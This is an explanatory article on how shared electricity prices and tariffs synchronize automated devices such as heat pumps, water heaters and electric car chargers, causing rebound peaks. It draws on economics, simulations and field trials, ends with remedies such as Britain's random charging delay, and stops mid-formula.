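# Synchronized responses of many automated agents to shared price signals

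## How one price can make many automated agents act together

A synchronized response to a price signal occurs when many devices or programs receive the same price, apply similar rules to it and act at the same moment. A price signal is a price sent to many agents to change what they do, such as a higher rate for electricity in the early evening or a higher fee for using a crowded computer network. Responders are the devices and programs that act on the signal without a person deciding each time, such as a home battery that charges whenever electricity falls below a certain price, or a car charger on a timer. Even if each responder does exactly what its owner wants, the combined effect may be far larger than the sender of the price intended. Much of the research concerns electricity, because supply and demand on a grid must match almost perfectly at every instant and generators are limited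 in how fast they can change their output.

### What the price is for

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the classic account of how prices coordinate people, using tin as its example. When a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears, the price rises, and tens of thousands of users use tin more sparingly without anyone giving an order. The price summarizes many scattered facts, so users don't need to know the cause of the scarcity or anything about one another. Hayek's claim was that people use less of what has become scarce, which doesn't establish how much their total use changes or how quickly. A responder that knows only the price can't tell how many others are about to respond the same way.

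Tin has a price because somebody owns it, but many harms have no owner who could charge for them. Pigou's examples in *The Economics of Welfare* include factory smoke that dirties a town's washing and cars that wear out public roads. The person who causes the damage bears little of it, and so causes too much. Pigou proposed a tax to close the gap between what an activity yields to the person doing it and what it yields to society as a whole. Economists call this an externality charge, or a Pigouvian tax, and it equals the harm that an action does to others.

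Suppose that running a machine for an hour costs the neighbours 3 euros. Without a charge, the owner runs it even in hours that are worth only 1 euro to him. With a charge of 3 euros an hour, he runs it only when his benefit exceeds the harm to the neighbours. To set the charge, the authority has to know the harm, but not what the machine is worth to anyone.

Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan (2021), in *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes*, state the argument for a whole population. Let q be the share of people who use a shared resource, such as a road. Let l(q) be the harm that this much use causes. Rank the people from the most to the least reluctant to give the road up, and let α(q) be what it costs the person at position q to go without. The total cost to society is then

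SC(q) = l(q) + ∫ α(x) dx, with the integral running from q to 1.

The first term is the harm from people who use the road, and the integral is the inconvenience to those who stay off it. At the minimum, adding one more user causes as much harm as it saves in inconvenience, so l′(q) = α(q), where l′ is the extra harm from a small increase in use. If every user must pay a charge t(q) = l′(q), people whose inconvenience from staying off would exceed the charge pay it and drive, and the rest stay off. This split minimizes the total of harm and inconvenience.

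### Getting to the resting point

This calculation identifies an equilibrium, a level of use that nobody wants to depart from once everyone is there, but it doesn't show how a population would reach it. The economist Franklin Fisher complained about this gap in a lecture, *The Stability of General Equilibrium* (1975). He thought it odd to base advice on the merits of an equilibrium "if there is no way to get there from here". In the usual account, an auctioneer raises the price of whatever is short, lowers the price of whatever is in surplus, and lets nobody trade until everything balances. Fisher called that auctioneer an inconvenient fiction at best. The account suits electricity even less well, because appliances draw power at every trial price along the way and the grid has to carry it.

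There may also be more than one resting point. If the extra harm from one more car levels off once traffic is bad enough, an additional car does little further damage on a jammed road, so the charge is low and the road stays jammed. Babaioff and colleagues show that a charge equal to the current extra harm (a Pigouvian tax) can hold a population in such a state, and that the resulting cost can exceed the optimum by any factor. This cannot happen if the extra harm always rises with use, because there is then only one resting point. Otherwise, a fixed charge offers a better guarantee. When the extra harm varies by at most a factor H between any two levels of use, a constant charge at the geometric mean of its highest and lowest values keeps the cost within √H times the optimum, or ten times when H = 100. No charge designed without knowledge of demand can guarantee a smaller factor. The worst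 case under the Pigouvian tax grows in proportion to H.

The game theorist William Sandholm studied the approach to the resting point in papers of 2002 and 2005. In his models, the authority continuously recalculates the charge from current conditions while people gradually switch to options that are better for them. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) explains that such a population reaches the single best state from any starting point, provided that each person's use makes the resource less attractive to the others. The same work notes that taxes and subsidies held at their permitted extremes would get there fastest, but it recommends milder prices that change continuously. This is a form of damping, a term for any rule that makes a price or a response move only part of the way at each step.

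The result also may not hold when drivers put different values on their time. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) shows that, in this case, a charge equal to the true harm at every instant can fail to bring traffic to its best arrangement. An alternative charge succeeds from any starting point, at least for two groups of drivers on a simple road network. The planner sees only total traffic on each route and calculates this charge as if the drivers had already sorted themselves in the best way, so it usually differs from the true harm while traffic is still adjusting.

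All of this work assumes that the population adjusts gradually. In Fujishima's model, a route gains drivers in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, so a small change in the charge moves only a few drivers, and the authority can watch the result before changing the charge again. Commuters may well behave like that, but ten thousand controllers with the same threshold do not. The reason a large group of devices is normally steady helps explain the difference.

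### Why independent choices average out

Suppose 10,000 devices each draw 1 kW when on, and each is on a tenth of the time, independently of the others. Their average total load is 10,000 × 0.1 × 1 kW = 1,000 kW. Each device's load has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 kW². Because the devices are independent, their variances add up to 900 kW², so the standard deviation of the total is √900 = 30 kW. The total is therefore within 60 kW of 1,000 kW about 95 per cent of the time.

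The total load is steady simply because there are so many devices. Its standard deviation is 30 per cent of the average load with 100 such devices, 3 per cent with 10,000 and 0.3 per cent with a million, because the relative spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of devices. Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022) observe the same effect among households in *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*. Each household's consumption fluctuates, but the load on a large grid is smooth. (Demand response means changing electricity use in reaction to a price or a request from the grid.) They then argue that this averaging depends on households acting independently, and that a common price removes that independence.

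If a price switches on all 10,000 devices together, they draw 10,000 kW, which is ten times the average and 300 standard deviations above it. Devices switching on independently would never reach that level, but a shared price can make it happen every day. The devices need not use more energy. If all of them are on for the same tenth of the day and off for the rest, the average is still 1,000 kW, and a monthly bill would show no change.

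Far weaker links between devices are enough to stop their fluctuations from averaging out. If the correlation between any two devices is ρ, the variance becomes 900 × (1 + 9,999ρ). A correlation of 0.01, which an observer of any two devices would hardly notice, raises the standard deviation from 30 kW to about 300 kW. At that correlation, adding more devices no longer helps, because the standard deviation stays near 30 per cent of the average load.

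### The conditions for synchronization

Five conditions together produce the effect.

- The responders receive the same signal. Different prices for different districts would divide them into groups.
- They follow the same decision rule. MIT News' *The too-smart-for-its-own-good grid* describes the plain version, in which too many people set their appliances to start when the price crosses one threshold. Factory settings can bring this about, but so can careful optimization: owners with similar equipment who each look for the cheapest settings against one price will tend to find the same ones.
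- The signal reaches them at the same moment. A published timetable does this as well as an internet connection, since every clock shows ten at once.
- They act fast and automatically. People forget, or are out, or finish dinner first, and their delays spread the response over hours.
- The work can wait. A lamp is no use later, whereas a battery or a car can charge at any time before its owner needs it.

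Delaying work also brings the devices into the same condition. In the model of Han and colleagues, the emptier a household's battery, the higher the price its controller will accept. During a long expensive spell, all the batteries run down, even if they started with quite different amounts of charge, and when the price drops they all begin to charge.

These conditions can hold to varying degrees. Slightly different thresholds or a few seconds of random delay weaken the link between devices, but judging by the correlation figures above, the link probably has to become very weak before the devices' actions average out again.

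### Synchronization, overshoot, oscillation and rebound peak

Synchronization means responders act at the same moment because they receive the same signal or follow the same schedule. Garden sprinklers that all start at six in the morning are synchronized, which is fine if the water main can supply them. Sometimes the sender of a price wants a synchronized response, for instance when a power station has just failed.

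Overshoot is a combined response larger than the change the price was meant to produce. For example, a grid operator who is 50 MW short might raise the price and get 120 MW from batteries, leaving a 70 MW surplus. Overshoot depends on the size of the response rather than its timing, so it could happen without synchronization, even if the batteries joined one by one over half an hour.

Oscillation is repeated swinging above and below an intended level, where the response to each swing causes the next. For example, a bridge's toll each morning might depend on the previous day's traffic. Heavy traffic on Monday leads to a high toll on Tuesday, which leaves the bridge empty. The toll is therefore low on Wednesday, and the bridge is jammed.

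A rebound peak is a new peak in demand that occurs when postponed consumption resumes all at once in cheap hours. If electricity becomes cheaper at ten in the evening, dishwashers that would have started at different times between six and ten all start at ten. The street's peak demand is then higher than before, even though the households wash the same number of dishes.

Which of these can occur depends partly on whether the agents' response changes later prices. In an open loop it does not. Under a tariff with fixed cheap hours, for example, the dishwashers may cause a rebound peak every night, but the tariff stays the same. In a closed loop the response changes the next price, as on the bridge. Synchronization, overshoot and rebound peaks can arise in both. Oscillation in the sense used here needs a closed loop, because one swing can lead to the next only by changing the price.

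MIT News uses "open loop" for the opposite case, in which demand affects the wholesale price but the wholesale price does not affect demand, because households pay a rate averaged over several months. Meters that pass the current price on to customers close the loop, and the MIT researchers Mardavij Roozbehani, Sanjoy Mitter and Munther Dahleh calculated that ordinary price movements could then cause dangerous swings in demand. Han and colleagues generate their price by a random process that households' purchases never alter, so their model can produce extreme peaks but cannot show whether those peaks would push the price up and set off an oscillation.

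### Reacting to a price and copying others

Herding, in which many agents make the same choice at once, has two quite different causes. In an example from Bikhchandani and Sharma's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2001), interest rates suddenly rise, shares become less attractive, and many investors sell without needing to know what the others are doing. The paper calls this "spurious herding" and reserves the term "herding" for investors who change their decision because they have seen what others decided.

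Copying can lead a whole group to the wrong choice even when every member reasons well. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which investors decide in turn whether to buy. Each has a private hint that is right with a probability slightly above one half, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the hints behind them. If the first two buy, the third should buy even when her own hint is against it, since the evidence from the other two outweighs it. Her purchase then reveals nothing about her hint, so the fourth investor and everyone after him are in the same position. The paper calls this an information cascade. When each hint is right 55 per cent of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice in 43.4 per cent of cases, only slightly better than the 45 per cent error rate of a single investor who trusts her own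 hint.

Thousands of devices can overload a shared power line when each reacts sensibly to a perfectly accurate price, even if none copies another. Bikhchandani and Sharma regard a common reaction to common news as efficient, but they leave aside cases in which one agent's action directly changes what another gains or loses. Their judgement does not carry over to a shared line, where this effect is the main concern because every device that switches on uses capacity that the others want.

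The two causes also call for different remedies. Sending the price to different groups at different times breaks up a shared reaction, but later groups can still imitate the first to move. Hiding the agents' choices from one another prevents this copying, but the agents will still react alike to the price. Bikhchandani and Sharma think it may be impossible to tell the two causes apart in market data. Telling them apart is easier with a simple device, because an engineer can check its inputs. A battery controller that reads only the price and its own charge, for example, cannot be copying its neighbours. Checking inputs is much less conclusive for language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out the actions, when they can read both a common price and one another's messages.

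## Thermostats and water heaters under time-of-use tariffs

A time-of-use tariff is an electricity price that changes at fixed, published hours. *Do Time-of-Use Prices Deliver Energy Savings at the Right Time?* (Fu, Novan and Smith, 2024) describes the tariff that became the default in Sacramento, California. In the summer of 2019, households there paid 28 cents per kilowatt-hour from five to eight on weekday evenings, 16 cents in the afternoon and late evening, and 12 cents from midnight to noon. The schedule does not respond to what households do, so this is an open loop. A room or a tank of water holds its temperature for a while, so heating, cooling and water-heating systems can shift their electricity use away from the expensive hours, but this can produce a rebound peak when those hours end.

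### How the peak forms

In winter, a thermostat starts the heat pump when the room cools to a lower limit and stops it when the room warms to an upper one. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (Müller and Jansen, 2018) estimates this cycle from electricity-meter and weather readings for houses on the Danish island of Bornholm. The estimates for an example house imply that when it is 10 °C outside, the pump runs for about 25 minutes and then stays off for about 68. If a hundred such houses are at different points in the cycle, about 27 pumps are running at any moment.

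Suppose electricity becomes expensive at five in the afternoon and every controller keeps its pump off until eight. Demand falls at five, when the 27 running pumps stop. The houses cool at the same rate from different starting temperatures, and by about ten past six all of them are below the lower limit. Normally each pump would have restarted when its house reached that limit, at a different time from the others, but now they all wait. At eight the price drops and all hundred pumps start, which raises demand to almost four times its usual level. Because the houses are colder than in a normal cycle, each pump also runs for longer, between 67 and 93 minutes instead of the usual 25 if the houses lose heat at a steady rate.

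After a shorter interruption, only some of the houses have cooled to the lower limit. Müller and Jansen estimate the extra demand from each pump at the restart as

rebound = T × r × (1 − d) × p

where T is the length of the interruption in hours, r is the share of the gap between the two limits that the house loses per hour, d is the share of the time that the pump normally runs, and p is its power. T × r is the probability that the house has reached its lower limit, and (1 − d) × p is the difference between the pump's full power and its usual average. The rebound is small in mild weather, when few houses cool that far. It is also close to zero in severe cold, because the pumps then run nearly all the time anyway. For 209 heat pumps on Bornholm, the model gave the largest rebounds, of 230 to 247 kW, after interruptions of more than an hour at outdoor temperatures between 11 and 16 °C.

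### How long the devices stay in step

In the example of the hundred houses, the pumps stop between 9.07 and 9.33 in the evening. None runs again until about 10.15, and by 10.40 almost all are running. Their starting times used to be spread over the full 93-minute cycle and now fall within 26 minutes. If the houses were identical and nobody disturbed them, this pattern would repeat indefinitely.

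*Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012) found similar swings in a simulated population of varied cooling devices. Raising their temperature setting by 0.4 °C made demand drop at once and then swing up and down, a little less each time. No price changed in response to these swings, so they were not oscillation in the closed-loop sense. Even after just ten minutes without power, more devices switched on than the interruption had switched off, because many rooms had passed their upper temperature limit in the meantime.

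Differences between devices eventually restore the variety in their timing. Two pumps that start together, one with a 90-minute cycle and the other with a 100-minute cycle, are half a cycle apart after seven and a half hours. Opened doors and long showers speed this up, while identical equipment slows it down. The extra demand ends sooner. *Demand Response by Aggregates of Domestic Water Heaters* (2023) reports a simulation in which the rebound was about as large as the reduction before it and lasted about an hour. A grid operator might therefore see demand return to normal while many of the heaters are still partly synchronized.

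### When every home finds its cheapest schedule

Software that schedules appliances to save money can produce the same peak. *Automated Residential Demand Response* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2012) introduced the name "rebound peaks" for the peaks that can arise when each home moves its flexible appliances to the cheapest part of a long window.

Li and colleagues also showed that supplying all the homes is cheapest when their combined consumption is flat, provided that the cost of supply is a homogeneous function of consumption. This means that doubling consumption in every hour always multiplies the cost by the same factor. For example, if the cost in each hour is the square of consumption, ten units spread evenly over two hours cost 5² + 5² = 50, whereas ten units in a single hour cost 100. Under a tariff with two prices, however, each home saves most by moving all its flexible consumption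 to the cheaper hour, even if the price difference is small.

The calculation inside each home can be simple. *Dynamic Management of Integrated Residential Energy Systems* (Muratori, 2013) presented an early version of a model in which software multiplies the power of each running appliance by the current price and adds up the results over time. It then picks the schedule with the lowest total that still finishes the laundry and charges the car by the deadline. The total does not depend on what other homes do, and Muratori called such systems "egoistic". The simulated residents behave differently from one another, each moving at random between nine states, such as sleeping, cooking or being away. The model's average demand came within about 1 per cent of metered data.

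In *Residential Demand Response*, Muratori and Rizzoni (2016) later ran large simulations in which software scheduled every controllable appliance, including plug-in cars, at the lowest cost. They concluded that simple time-varying tariffs might create pronounced rebound peaks if many homes adopted such software. Differences in residents' habits evidently did not prevent these peaks, because the software overrides much of the variation in when people would have used their appliances.

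The second peak can be lower than the first. *MARL-iDR* (2023) simulated households whose software learned by trial and error how to respond to payments for using less electricity. On one July day, the payments reduced an original peak of 102.7 kW, but after they stopped, a second peak of 90.7 kW arose at around seven in the evening, still above the target. A simpler, short-sighted method tested in the same study produced no rebound and cut the peak further, so more sophisticated software does not necessarily solve the problem.

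### What automation changes in real homes

All these simulations assume that appliances respond automatically. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a 17-month experiment that measured how much difference automation makes. It involved a Canadian electricity company and about 1,000 households. Three or four times a month, households in three of the experiment's groups could earn money by using less electricity for three hours in the morning or evening. One group had to adjust its appliances by hand. Another had equipment for switching heaters, water tanks or car chargers from a phone. A third had the same equipment, but the company operated it unless the household opted out by pressing a button.

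The automated households cut their consumption by 26.3 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent for those that adjusted appliances by hand and 4.8 per cent for those with phone control. The equipment alone therefore had no measurable effect, and the difference came from removing the need for somebody to act. The automated households still saved about 22 per cent on days when they never opened the company's app, compared with roughly 2 per cent in the other two groups.

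Offering households $6 instead of $3 for halving consumption had no detectable effect on their response. This is unsurprising in the automated group, because the company decided how far to turn devices down. But the result suggests that a utility might not be able to shrink an automated response by narrowing the gap between its prices, since a controller that simply waits for the cheaper period will do so even if the saving is small.

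Evidence from actual time-of-use tariffs supports this. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, describes an experiment in Ontario, where peak prices were twice the off-peak price. Ecobee, a maker of smart thermostats, offered its customers software that adjusts the temperature automatically as the price changes, and the researchers randomly chose 2,133 of them to receive encouragement to use it. Users' air conditioners ran about 60 per cent less in the peak hours and cooled the house in advance in the early morning. Very few users later turned the feature off.

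In Sacramento, Fu and colleagues compared 132 homes that had Ecobee thermostats but did not use that software with 155 homes outside the area of the new tariff. Residents under the tariff set their thermostats about 1 °F higher between five and eight, and their air conditioners ran 14 per cent less. The price had doubled, so the price elasticity was −0.14, meaning that a one per cent rise in price reduced air-conditioner use by 0.14 per cent. The Ontario effect was about four times as large, but automation probably explains only part of the gap, because the two studies also differ in climate, tariff hours and design.

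Even the weaker response was large in total. Sacramento's electricity company had 1.5 million residential consumers, and its load fell by nearly 150 MW during the expensive hours on summer weekdays. A tariff can evidently move a lot of demand without special software. That demand returns more sharply if thermostats all turn the air conditioning back up at eight than if people do it themselves at different times.

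### Rebounds measured in the field

Bailey and colleagues observed a rebound, which they call a "snap-back". In the automated group, average consumption jumped as soon as each three-hour event ended, which fits water tanks and homes reheating and cars resuming their charge. However, each household had its own random schedule of three or four events a month, so perhaps 25 or 30 of the 177 automated households had one on any given weekday, some in the morning and some in the evening. The experiment therefore recorded the jump in individual households, but the jumps did not build up on the network. They would have coincided if the company had chosen the same evening for everyone.

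In *Using Synchronization as an Indicator of Controllability in a Fleet of Water Heaters*, Tsybina, Lebakula and colleagues, mostly from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, studied 46 townhouses in an Atlanta neighbourhood with identical water heaters. The electricity company sent all the heaters the same hourly price signal, set high when it wanted less demand, and a controller scheduled each heater to keep the cost down. The researchers compared two weeks under this control in October and November 2022 with two weeks without it in September.

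The evening peak moved later. Tsybina and colleagues recorded every ten minutes which heaters were on and calculated a distance between the heaters' on-off patterns, which was smaller when more heaters were doing the same thing. At 10 p.m., demand tended to be higher when distances were smaller (correlation −0.63). By 11 p.m. the correlation had weakened to −0.38, probably because some tanks had finished reheating. They also found some convergence in the September weeks and concluded that part of the peak was natural, since people take showers at similar times. The reductions they measured at 6 and 7 p.m. were small, at 0.4 and 0.8 kW for the whole neighbourhood.

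Two related Oak Ridge studies support the finding for water heaters. *The Empirical Effect of Fleet Optimization on Synchronization and Rebound Effects* (2023) found that 42 heaters in Atlanta behaved more alike when a controller optimized them than when it was idle. *Synchronization and Rebound Effects in Residential Loads* (2024) found both synchronization and rebound in water heaters but neither in heating and cooling systems. Heaters in homes that used a lot of hot water were more susceptible, which is plausible because a tank needs a long reheat after several showers but hardly any when it is still nearly full of hot water. The lack of either effect in heating and cooling systems suggests that some thermostats may not behave like the ones in the simulations.

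The clearest measurement of many homes restarting together comes from Bornholm, where Müller and Jansen carried out more than 70 tests. In one, they switched off the heat pumps in 141 houses at 10 p.m. and released them an hour later. Demand fell by an average of 159.1 kW during the hour, then rose to 128.1 kW above normal. The researchers controlled the pumps directly, without using a price signal.

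None of these three field trials recorded a rebound peak on a distribution network under a time-of-use tariff. The Canadian households didn't share a schedule, the Danish households didn't respond to a price, and the Atlanta trial measured only the load of 46 water heaters. The physical mechanism is well established, but estimates of the peak's size on a real network under such a tariff still come mainly from simulations.

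### Do differences between houses spread the peak?

Variation among houses and heat pumps does not necessarily stagger their restarts on its own. On Bornholm, the houses differed in size and in how well they held heat, and the heat pumps were of various makes, types and ages. On average, about 12 per cent of the pumps did not switch off when signalled, but most of the others came back on together when the signal ended.

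The estimates for individual houses help explain why. At 0 °C outside, the example house cools from its upper to its lower limit in about 35 minutes. A house that loses heat a third as fast takes an hour and three-quarters. After a three-hour expensive period, both houses are below their limit, and their pumps switch on as soon as they can. The pumps then run for different lengths of time, which spreads out the end of the rebound much more than its beginning. The objection is stronger for a short interruption, after which the better-insulated house might not need to restart its pump at once.

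Müller and Jansen predicted 105.6 kW for the test with 141 houses, but the actual figure was 128.1 kW, even though their prediction took each house's properties into account. Across the tests, their median error was 6.7 per cent for the reduction in demand and 22.9 per cent for the rebound. They say the rebound is difficult to predict because it depends heavily on how closely the pumps synchronize when they resume.

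A controller can still use differences between houses to reduce the rebound in demand. In the first of two tests with 74 houses, Müller and Jansen released all the heat pumps at noon, which caused a rebound of 64.8 kW. In the second, they staggered the releases over up to 45 minutes, based on how long each house could go without heating, and the rebound stayed below 32.6 kW. The houses were equally varied in both tests, so the staggering reduced the peak.

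### Synchronization without a price

Thermostats can synchronize demand even without price differences. Slashdot's *Smart Thermostats Inadvertently Strain Electric Power Grids* (2022) reproduces Cornell University's account of a study by its researchers Lee and Zhang. They examined winter data from smart thermostats in more than 2,200 homes in New York State. Most owners had kept the factory settings, which turn the heating down at night and up again before people wake. When hundreds of homes do this at six, demand peaks at about five past six. According to the study, the shared schedules make the peak almost 50 per cent worse.

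That figure probably describes a future grid better than the one in 2022. The study concerns what would happen as homes switch to electric heating. Zhang told Utility Dive, a trade publication, "I'm not saying we have this problem right now", and explained that heat pumps were still relatively rare. Lee and Zhang directly observed only how people set their thermostats.

Synchronized heating is easier to correct when it comes from a factory default than when it comes from a tariff. A manufacturer could ship thermostats with waking times scattered between 5:30 and 6:30, and few owners would notice or mind. Under a time-of-use tariff, an owner who starts heating half an hour before the cheap period pays more, and one who starts half an hour after it begins waits longer in a cold house. Both have a reason to go back to starting exactly when the price drops.

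### Spreading the restart

One remedy is to give households different cheap hours. Muratori and Rizzoni propose two such tariffs, Multi-TOU (time of use) and Multi-CPP (critical peak pricing), which, as the names suggest, replace a single price schedule with several. Under critical peak pricing, the utility raises the price steeply on a few days of exceptional demand. For electric cars, *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) cites a simulation of a South Australian network in which staggered off-peak hours prevented transformers from overloading.

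How much staggering helps depends on how long the rebound lasts. If it lasts an hour and four equal groups start half an hour apart, no more than two groups overlap, and the peak is about half as high. If the groups start five minutes apart, all four overlap for most of the hour and the peak barely falls. The groups also have to be mixed within each street. Giving a whole district the same cheap hours would help the power stations, but the local transformer would still have to supply all its homes at once. With mixed groups, neighbours would pay different prices at the same moment, which some would surely think unfair.

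A company that controls the appliances directly can limit the rebound without changing the tariff. Bailey and colleagues suggest that it could stagger the start or end of each interruption between households, or turn devices down only partway. In *Demand Response by Aggregates of Domestic Water Heaters*, the rebound disappeared when the controller restored the simulated heaters' temperature setting gradually instead of all at once. With this method, some people wait longer for their hot water.

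## Electric cars that start charging when the cheap hours begin

A car charger can start at a set time, whereas a thermostat switches the heating on only once the room has cooled. If a tariff becomes cheap at 00:30, an owner who gets home at 18:00 plugs in the car and sets a timer for 00:30, as does everyone else in the street on the same tariff. Every car that needs charging then starts drawing full power at the same minute, regardless of how full its battery is or how well the house holds heat.

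A fast home charger draws 5 to 12 kW, compared with 1 to 4 kW for an air conditioner, clothes dryer or oven (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, 2024). A local transformer usually serves fewer than a dozen homes, so a few cars charging together can overload it. Most electric cars come with an app that schedules charging, and many of these apps can identify the cheap hours automatically.

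### Peaks in the middle of the night

An early example comes from San Diego, where electricity was cheapest between midnight and 5 a.m. The US Department of Energy reported a pronounced spike in charging after midnight among the cars in a study there. On a typical weekday, their combined demand at home passed 1 MW at 1:30 a.m. and had fallen to 0.03 MW by 6 a.m.

Rowland's *The emerging EV overnight demand peak* gives more recent figures from Britain. Her employer, Energy Systems Catapult, is a research organization that collects smart-meter data from volunteer households. For one week in November 2024, the organization compared 446 homes without an electric car with 408 homes that had an electric car and a charger. The homes without electric cars used most electricity between 5 and 5.30 p.m. In the homes with electric cars, demand jumped at 00:30, when the cheap rate of a popular tariff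 called Octopus Go begins, and fell sharply at 05:30, when it ends. Across the whole sample, the night peak was twice as high as the early evening peak. In groups where every home had an electric car, it was about four times as high.

Rowland calls this herding, and the cause is a shared tariff rather than drivers copying one another. No demand-response trial was running in these homes that week, so the peak reflects ordinary behaviour. It does not describe the national grid, because about 48 per cent of the homes in the sample had a charger, compared with around 3 per cent of British homes. But owners typically charge at home only two or three times a week, so Rowland estimates that the sample might show only a third to a half of the demand that could occur if everyone charged on the same night, perhaps before a bank holiday.

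The night peak overtakes the evening peak, roughly estimated, when about 25 per cent of homes have electric cars. This assumes that the ratio of the night peak to the evening peak grows in proportion to the share of homes with cars. The estimate is about the same whether it is based on the ratio of two at 48 per cent or the ratio of four at 100 per cent.

Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, reached a similar figure by feeding charging data recorded in 96 homes into computer models of two local networks, one with 120 households and the other with 205. A new peak appeared at around one in the morning. It was about as high as the evening peak when 20 to 30 per cent of homes had electric cars, and higher when more did. At its largest it was between 2.4 and 4 times the evening peak, depending on the network. The cars' distance from the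 transformer made almost no difference.

The threshold was 30 per cent in every network they modelled, so they suggest it may hold generally. But all the simulations used charging data from the same 96 homes and gave the other homes the same demand, so the agreement between networks is weaker evidence than it seems. The 96 homes also came from the same pool of volunteers as Rowland's.

### A tariff experiment in Alberta

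Neither British study had a comparison group of similar drivers on a flat tariff. A 2023 experiment by Bailey and colleagues, separate from their trial of automated appliances, did. They recruited the owners of 202 electric cars in Alberta and randomly divided the cars into three groups. Owners in the first group stayed on a flat price. Those in the second earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. A company managed the charging of cars in the third group.

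Few streets yet have ten electric cars on one transformer, so the researchers simulated the transformers but used real cars' charging data. They randomly assigned the cars to "virtual transformers" of ten vehicles each. For each day, they drew a transformer capacity between 12 and 24 kW and subtracted the usual demand of ten households. The remainder was available for charging, and any charging above it counted as a violation.

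The reward for charging at night reduced violations in the expensive hours by 51 per cent but increased them in the cheap hours by 133 per cent. Before the experiment, violations in this group averaged 0.98 kWh per hour in the expensive period and 0.62 kWh in the cheap one. The estimated effect raises the cheap-period average to about 1.45 kWh, which is higher than the expensive-period average was before the experiment. Peak demand on an average transformer was 24 per cent higher than in the flat-price group. The reward was equivalent to a price cut of only about 19 per cent, less than many real tariffs offer. The journal version, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), reports the same main finding.

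The working paper explains the result with a rule for sizing transformers that two French engineers, Boiteux and Stasi, published in 1964. The required capacity is

q = Σ (q̄ᵢ + λ Kᵢ σᵢ)

where q̄ᵢ is the average peak demand of household i, σᵢ is how much its demand varies, Kᵢ is the correlation between its variations and those of the whole group, and λ is a safety factor. A car charger increases σᵢ, and a shared cheap period increases Kᵢ.

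Suppose ten homes each have an average load of 2 kW with a variation of 3 kW, and λ is 2. If their loads vary independently, K is 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the street needs a 39 kW transformer. If the loads all rise and fall together, K is 1 and the street needs an 80 kW transformer.

### The "avalanche effect"

Researchers had simulated this problem long before there were enough cars to measure it. *Implementing Flexible Demand* (Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) mentions an "avalanche effect" in which all cars charge at the cheapest time. It cites *Grid integration of intermittent renewable energy sources using price-responsive plug-in electric vehicles* (Dallinger and Wietschel, 2011), which credits the term to Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*.

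Dallinger and Wietschel modelled Germany in 2030 with 12 million plug-in cars. They simulated 12,000 cars, each representing 1,000, and based their journeys on a national travel survey. After every trip, each car used an electricity price forecast to calculate its cheapest charging schedule. The cars belonged to separate pools, each of which bought electricity as a unit. When three of the pools received the same forecast, their demand over time was nearly identical.

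Charging still varied somewhat between cars, because they came home at different times and needed different amounts of electricity. A car that could not fill its battery in the cheapest interval also charged in the next cheapest. These differences did little to spread the load, probably because the fleet could charge so quickly. By the paper's figures, it could draw 54 GW in total and used about 49 GWh a day for driving, so an average day's charging would fit into less than an hour at full power.

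The remedy in the model was to let the cars' plans change the price, which closed the feedback loop. The pools planned one after another, and each forecast included the demand that earlier pools had scheduled. For individual cars, a local grid fee made an hour more expensive once another car had chosen it. The fee was 30u² + 0.5, where u is the share of the transformer's capacity already in use, so it more than tripled as u rose from 25 to 50 per cent. With 100 households and 100 cars on one transformer, the load rose only from about 25 to 35 per cent of capacity.

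These results depend on generous assumptions. Every car had access to the plans of those before it, and the model forecast all other demand perfectly. Dallinger and Wietschel acknowledged that no such system existed, and that German rules at the time did not allow a different tariff for each customer. They also assumed that cars would shift their charging for any saving, however small, but doubted whether real drivers would. That assumption is probably close to correct for drivers who leave the decision to an app.

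### Britain's compulsory random delay

Kühnlenz and colleagues point out that identical machines looking for the cheapest hour would very likely switch on in the same second. The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* address this for chargers sold for use at home or at work. Regulation 11 requires each charger to wait for a random time before it starts charging or changes its power. By default the wait is up to 600 seconds, and the charger picks a new value, to the nearest second, each time. It must also be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable over a communications network, so delays could be extended to as much as half an hour without anyone visiting the charger.

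The owner or another user of the charger can override the delay each time it occurs, unless doing so could endanger health or safety. Someone who needs to leave soon does not have to wait. The delay does not apply if something else has already imposed an equivalent one, or while the charger is providing "response DSR services", the law's term for a kind of demand response. These services have to react quickly, so a random wait would presumably defeat their purpose.

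Regulation 10 of the same law could make the delay more necessary. It requires chargers to come with preset charging hours outside the peak periods, defined as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. The owner can accept, change or remove these hours at first use. If a manufacturer set every unit to start at 10 p.m. and most owners accepted, the cars would synchronize as thermostats with the same factory settings do.

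In its impact assessment, the UK Government named grid stability as one of the objectives of the regulations, alongside security, privacy and the ability to switch supplier. Its guidance for sellers gives a broader aim, to manage the extra demand from electric cars. The certification company BSI explains in *Smart EV charging regulations requirements* that the delay protects the grid from destabilizing when many chargers operate at once.

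In August 2026, the official legislation website carried only the original version of these regulations, so the rule may have been amended since. The 2021 text applies only to car chargers and imposes no delay on heat pumps or home batteries.

### What ten minutes can and cannot do

If a million 7 kW chargers start at the same moment, demand jumps by 7 GW at once. Over three hours, each charger supplies 21 kWh, close to the 22 kWh that the Alberta cars took in a day. With random delays of up to ten minutes, about 1,700 chargers start each second, and demand rises by about 12 MW a second, which gives power stations and grid operators time to respond. But after ten minutes all the chargers are running, and the load is still 7 GW.

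If the start times are spread evenly over a period D and each session lasts S, the highest load is

N × p × min(1, S/D)

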